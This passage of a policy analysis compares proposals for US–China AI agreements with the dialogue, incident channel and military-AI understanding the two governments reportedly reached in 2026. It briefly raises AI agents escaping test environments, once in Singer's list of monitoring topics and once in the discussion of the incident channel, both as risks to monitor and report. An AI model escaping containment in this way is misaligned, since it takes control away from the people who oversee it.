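Some researchers want a much stricter agreement than either Plan A or the Center for American Progress proposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous AI research until development could continue safely. People would keep access to today's safe applications.

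Scott Singer rejected such schemes in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), published in Foreign Policy on the same day that Bessent ruled out a pause. He argued that the two countries could not write a comprehensive treaty while they still disagreed about which AI risks were most serious. He also rejected the view, close to McGuire's, that talks can succeed only when China is desperate. But he warned against settling only for rules that both sides can accept today, because the technology could soon make them obsolete.

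Singer would have the governments begin with a series of small measures to prevent extreme risks, manage crises and develop verification tools. Technical experts would compare their general approaches and keep the details of dangerous tests to themselves. For example, they could discuss:

- how to test more models for more kinds of threat;
- how to use AI systems to find and respond to threats;
- how to monitor agents so that they do not escape from test environments;
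- how American experts decided who should have access to Mythos.

Singer wants both governments to build verification tools that would make their promises to each other more credible later, though he does not ask either to slow down. The tools will take time to develop, so governments that might want a slowdown in 2028 have reason to start now. But small steps may take too long. If Pachocki is right that companies cannot responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, a slowdown could become necessary before the governments have built the trust Singer hopes for.

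Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, and Matt Sheehan took a similar position two days before the talks, writing in TIME that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down but they still have plenty to talk about" (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, 2026). That fits the case for "AI safety in parallel" that Sheehan made in July for the Carnegie Endowment, where he noted that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful.

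| Proposal | Slow development? | What the governments would do first |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, until it is safe to continue | Limit training and ban dangerous research |
| AI Futures Project | Yes, beginning with a temporary pause | Declare computing power and trace chips |
| Center for American Progress | Perhaps later | Discuss pacing openly and set up a working group on it |
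| Singer | Not now | Hold technical exchanges, prepare for crises and develop verification tools |
| Gewirtz and Sheehan | Not now | Talk about AI risks without waiting for agreement on a slowdown |

The last three proposals are mostly compatible and differ mainly on whether American officials should bring up a slowdown at the first meeting. Asking would take little effort and could reveal whether Bessent was right about China. It could also give engineers a political reason to work on verification. But a Chinese delegation that suspected a plan to contain China might become less willing to discuss testing or incidents, and a flat refusal would help Americans who oppose any limits.

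It would probably be better to give the briefing on Hugging Face first and ask about pacing only if the Chinese officials took the danger seriously. If either government refused to engage, Conner, Murphy and Fritz wanted other countries, companies and civil society to keep the discussion going, as scientists and climate campaigners have done when major governments were indifferent or hostile.

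## What the two governments agreed, compared with the proposals

At the September talks and the summit a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for AI incidents and meet again in November. They agreed on nothing that would slow AI development. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, but it is unclear whether their officials held the promised round of AI talks.

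### From proposal to agreement

After meeting He Lifeng on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in about two months. Lim and Kok reported that Bessent described the notification system as a US proposal, so at that point Beijing had not publicly accepted it.

The Chinese account of the meeting was mostly about trade. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on the economy and added one sentence about AI at the end. The three participants it named were He, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. None of them runs an agency that tests models, though technical staff may have attended.

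Bessent went further in a CNBC interview soon afterwards, saying that both sides had agreed to a formal dialogue and an emergency line, according to now財經's Chinese-language report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He wanted the two governments to reach a common view of the main risks, and he named out-of-control AI agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace.

Trump sounded much less interested. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) concluded in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the administration's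 public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy.

Washington then issued a fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing's account appeared in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel but described them differently.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
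|---|---|---|
| Meeting of 20 September | A new AI dialogue and a proposed notification system | Trade consultations that included a first dialogue on AI |
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | Reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents the channel covers | Those that could threaten national security; in later remarks, "serious" ones | "AI-related incidents" |

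The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The name could matter because an official who took "super intelligence" literally would report far fewer incidents than one who took it to mean any AI.

The last row of the table shows a more immediate problem. The Hugging Face break-in was plainly a serious AI-related incident, but Washington could argue that it did not threaten anyone's national security. Under the narrowest of the three descriptions, Washington might have had no reason to send a message.

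China's mention of benefits also widens the agenda, because it would give Chinese delegates an opening to raise American restrictions on technology.

Outside the AI dialogue, the two governments also promised at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. If a military AI system caused an incident, officials would need to know whether to use the AI channel or the military one, and neither government has publicly settled that.

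### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent previewed the next Trump–Xi meeting in a speech in New York. He said it would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would share methods of testing models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's summary of the evening, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), reports that Xie called for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture, but mentions nothing from him on testing or an alert channel. The summary may have omitted such remarks, so this is only weak evidence that Beijing cared less about these issues. Still, most of the public detail about the dialogue was coming from Bessent. In May the reverse was true, as CSIS noted at the time.

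Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

Bessent first said that the commitment covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that a human must be involved before a major operation begins. The last version would constrain either military very little, because a general could satisfy it by ordering an attack and then letting autonomous drones choose every target. Only the first and broadest version would contradict McGuire's view that the nuclear decision is a special case.

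The nuclear statement of 2024 was firmer because the White House put an exact sentence in its readout. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by 28 November neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not list them. BigGo aggregates news from elsewhere, so its phrase is weak evidence of any agreement beyond what Bessent described. The article also reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

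The two presidents discussed AI, but it is not known whether ministers or technical experts held their own round of talks. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the emergency line. AsiaOne's report of his remarks after the trip covers what the presidents agreed, but mentions no separate session on AI, list of participants or date for another round.

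Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. In early December it was still unknown whether either government could send a message through it.

EconoTimes also reported that Bessent thinks each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. He did not mention the questions a victim's government would need to ask, as in the Chengdu hospital example, but he did not rule them out.

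### AI inside the trade talks

On 24 September, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry could call it the first because it specified the mechanism; the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

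The New York meeting was the eighth round of those consultations. The officials also discussed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the arrangements they had reached in Kuala Lumpur. The ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two sides' leads for the AI dialogue in the Chinese text of its statement, 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. It added that China would stay in close contact about follow-up work under the same mechanism. The statement's sentence about follow-up work might refer only to tariffs, but it comes directly after the one about AI.

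Thorbecke wanted the two governments to keep AI safety separate from their economic competition. In form, they did the opposite by assigning AI safety to their tariff negotiators and discussing it in the same round of talks as tariffs.

Although the subjects shared a forum, Washington seems to have followed the common advice not to loosen chip controls in return for promises about safety. Roytburg reported that looser controls were among Xi's main requests for the summit, but Xi does not appear to have got them. In November Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. On the Monday of the Shenzhen week, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

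Xiao had advised against new restrictions just before a dialogue, but new rules came three days before the two presidents met. The meeting went ahead anyway. The public accounts don't show whether the rules made Chinese officials more guarded, as Xiao had feared.

The arrangement may help the AI dialogue because the trade consultations already have leaders, staff and a habit of meeting, all of which the Geneva talks lacked. But a breakdown over tariffs could now end the AI dialogue too. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may have to settle both the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

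### The results, instrument by instrument

The table shows the status of the proposals in early December 2026. A proposal would count as "adopted" if both governments had agreed to its main part and begun to carry it out.

| Instrument | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subjects (Kimmel) | Partly adopted | Bessent named non-state actors and out-of-control agents; the reported results include no working group on CBRNe threats |
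| Standing dialogue (Bishop) | Partly adopted | Both governments announced a dialogue and a November meeting; whether that round took place is unknown |
| Mutual visibility (Thorbecke) | Partly adopted | Xinhua reported an agreement to exchange views on risks; whether the exchange on testing took place is unknown |
| Separation from trade (Thorbecke) | Not adopted | China's Commerce Ministry placed the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations |
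| Rules of conduct (Khalid) | Not adopted | The reported results include none of Khalid's three rules |
| Incident channel (Center for American Progress) | Partly adopted | Both governments announced it; EconoTimes found no public word on its staff or procedures |
| Pacing (Center for American Progress) | Not adopted | Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", Roytburg reported; the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down |

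The two governments came closest to meeting Kimmel's minimum for the summit. The meeting of 20 September showed that officials had acted on the May agreement. But Kimmel wanted an acknowledgement of catastrophic risks, and Xinhua wrote only of "AI-related risks and benefits".

Bessent's and Kimmel's lists of subjects both include non-state actors. But Bessent connected them with cyberspace, which was not among Kimmel's four leading subjects, and there is no sign that the governments chose biological or chemical weapons as a starting point. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei had suggested a starting point close to Kimmel's. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and only then create a global alert system, whereas Washington and Beijing began with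 that system.

The Center for American Progress asked for five deliverables, and the governments agreed to something like two of them. They announced an emergency line and set a date for another meeting before the end of the year, though that meeting was not about pacing. The reported results do not include a definition of a "genuine security threat", a declaration on publishing safety research or a joint statement about loss of control.

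In public, the administration left pacing to companies, though American officials may have asked their Chinese counterparts about it in private. Bessent told CNBC that AI laboratories were responsible for what they built and could slow down whenever they wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave this view some support when he told the Security Council that his company had slowed development before and would do so again. But neither statement removed the competitive pressure that the employees' open letter had described.

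Trump was more broadly reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By November, Bessent was describing a dialogue about testing and serious incidents. The dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The two governments agreed to none of Khalid's rules. The understanding on military decisions is a kind of rule of conduct, but it covers none of Khalid's three subjects. The incident channel could help a little with autonomous systems that act without orders. A government would learn through it that a foreign agent had escaped, but the other side would not have to stop the agent or repair the damage.

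### Ideas that were already on the agenda

The analysts' advice may not have caused the results that resemble it. In their reported remarks, neither Bessent nor the Chinese Commerce Ministry cited any of the September proposals, and most of the ideas that succeeded predated them.

| Result | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Trump and Xi agreed to it in May 2026, as Xinhua reported |
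| Focus on non-state actors | Bessent described it as the purpose of the talks in May |
| Incident channel | Christian Ruhl proposed a hotline in 2024; Elmgren and Koh published a detailed plan soon after the May summit |
| Human control of military decisions | Biden and Xi made their narrower statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024 |

The incident channel is the item most likely to have been influenced by a published proposal, because the Center for American Progress called for a "red phone" only ten days before Bessent announced his notification system. But the American agenda that Reuters reported on 4 September already included sharing information about cyberattacks, and a notification system is an obvious next step. Bessent's staff could have got the idea from the Center's report, Elmgren and Koh, earlier hotlines or their own discussions.

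A government plan can resemble a proposal without having been inspired by it. Roytburg points out that Bessent's system resembled what Amodei requested at the Security Council, but Amodei spoke on 23 September, three days after Bessent announced the idea, so that speech cannot have inspired it.

The most specific result from Shenzhen, on military decisions, was not a central request in any of the September proposals. Sun Chenghao's advice in May to build on the nuclear statement was closer to this result, but Bessent reported neither of the additions Sun wanted.

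The proposals may still have had an effect. Officials may have read them, and advice can help a government decide how to carry out an idea it already has. Establishing influence would require a draft, a memo or an account from a member of one of the delegations.

### What experts made of the results

In the first American assessment of the summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that it had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. They last updated their article a few hours before the White House published its fact sheet. Their description is still partly right, because the two announcements that followed were short and had none of the detail that a working agreement would need.

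George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, had called the 20 September meeting a success simply because both sides promised to continue. He thought substance would come only after they had built trust, and that future meetings might then take up harder subjects such as distillation and the use of AI in weapons. Military use came up within two months despite little sign that trust had grown, perhaps because the vague wording allowed it.

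Sun was more hopeful about the channel because it did not require the two governments to trust each other first. He told Lim and Kok that they only had to accept that they shared some vulnerabilities. If the channel came into operation, he said, it would be the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises.

During Xi's visit, Sun recommended in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two governments name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notification, and arrange regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Zhou Bo, his colleague at Tsinghua, also wanted clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. Both spoke before the summit results came out, so their list is a fair standard for judging those results. Bessent and He Lifeng are the known leads, but as of November the governments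 had not announced the departments behind them, which incidents require notification, or a schedule for the expert discussions.

Experts were still working on such arrangements two weeks after the summit, when they met at the Brookings Institution for a discussion covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Zhou set a much lower bar for the dialogue as a whole, saying that "as long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing."

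Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher, thought the two governments could easily set up an alert system but doubted they would use it well. He also expected it to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep looking for an advantage. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen support that expectation. In the same interview in which he praised the military understanding, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.
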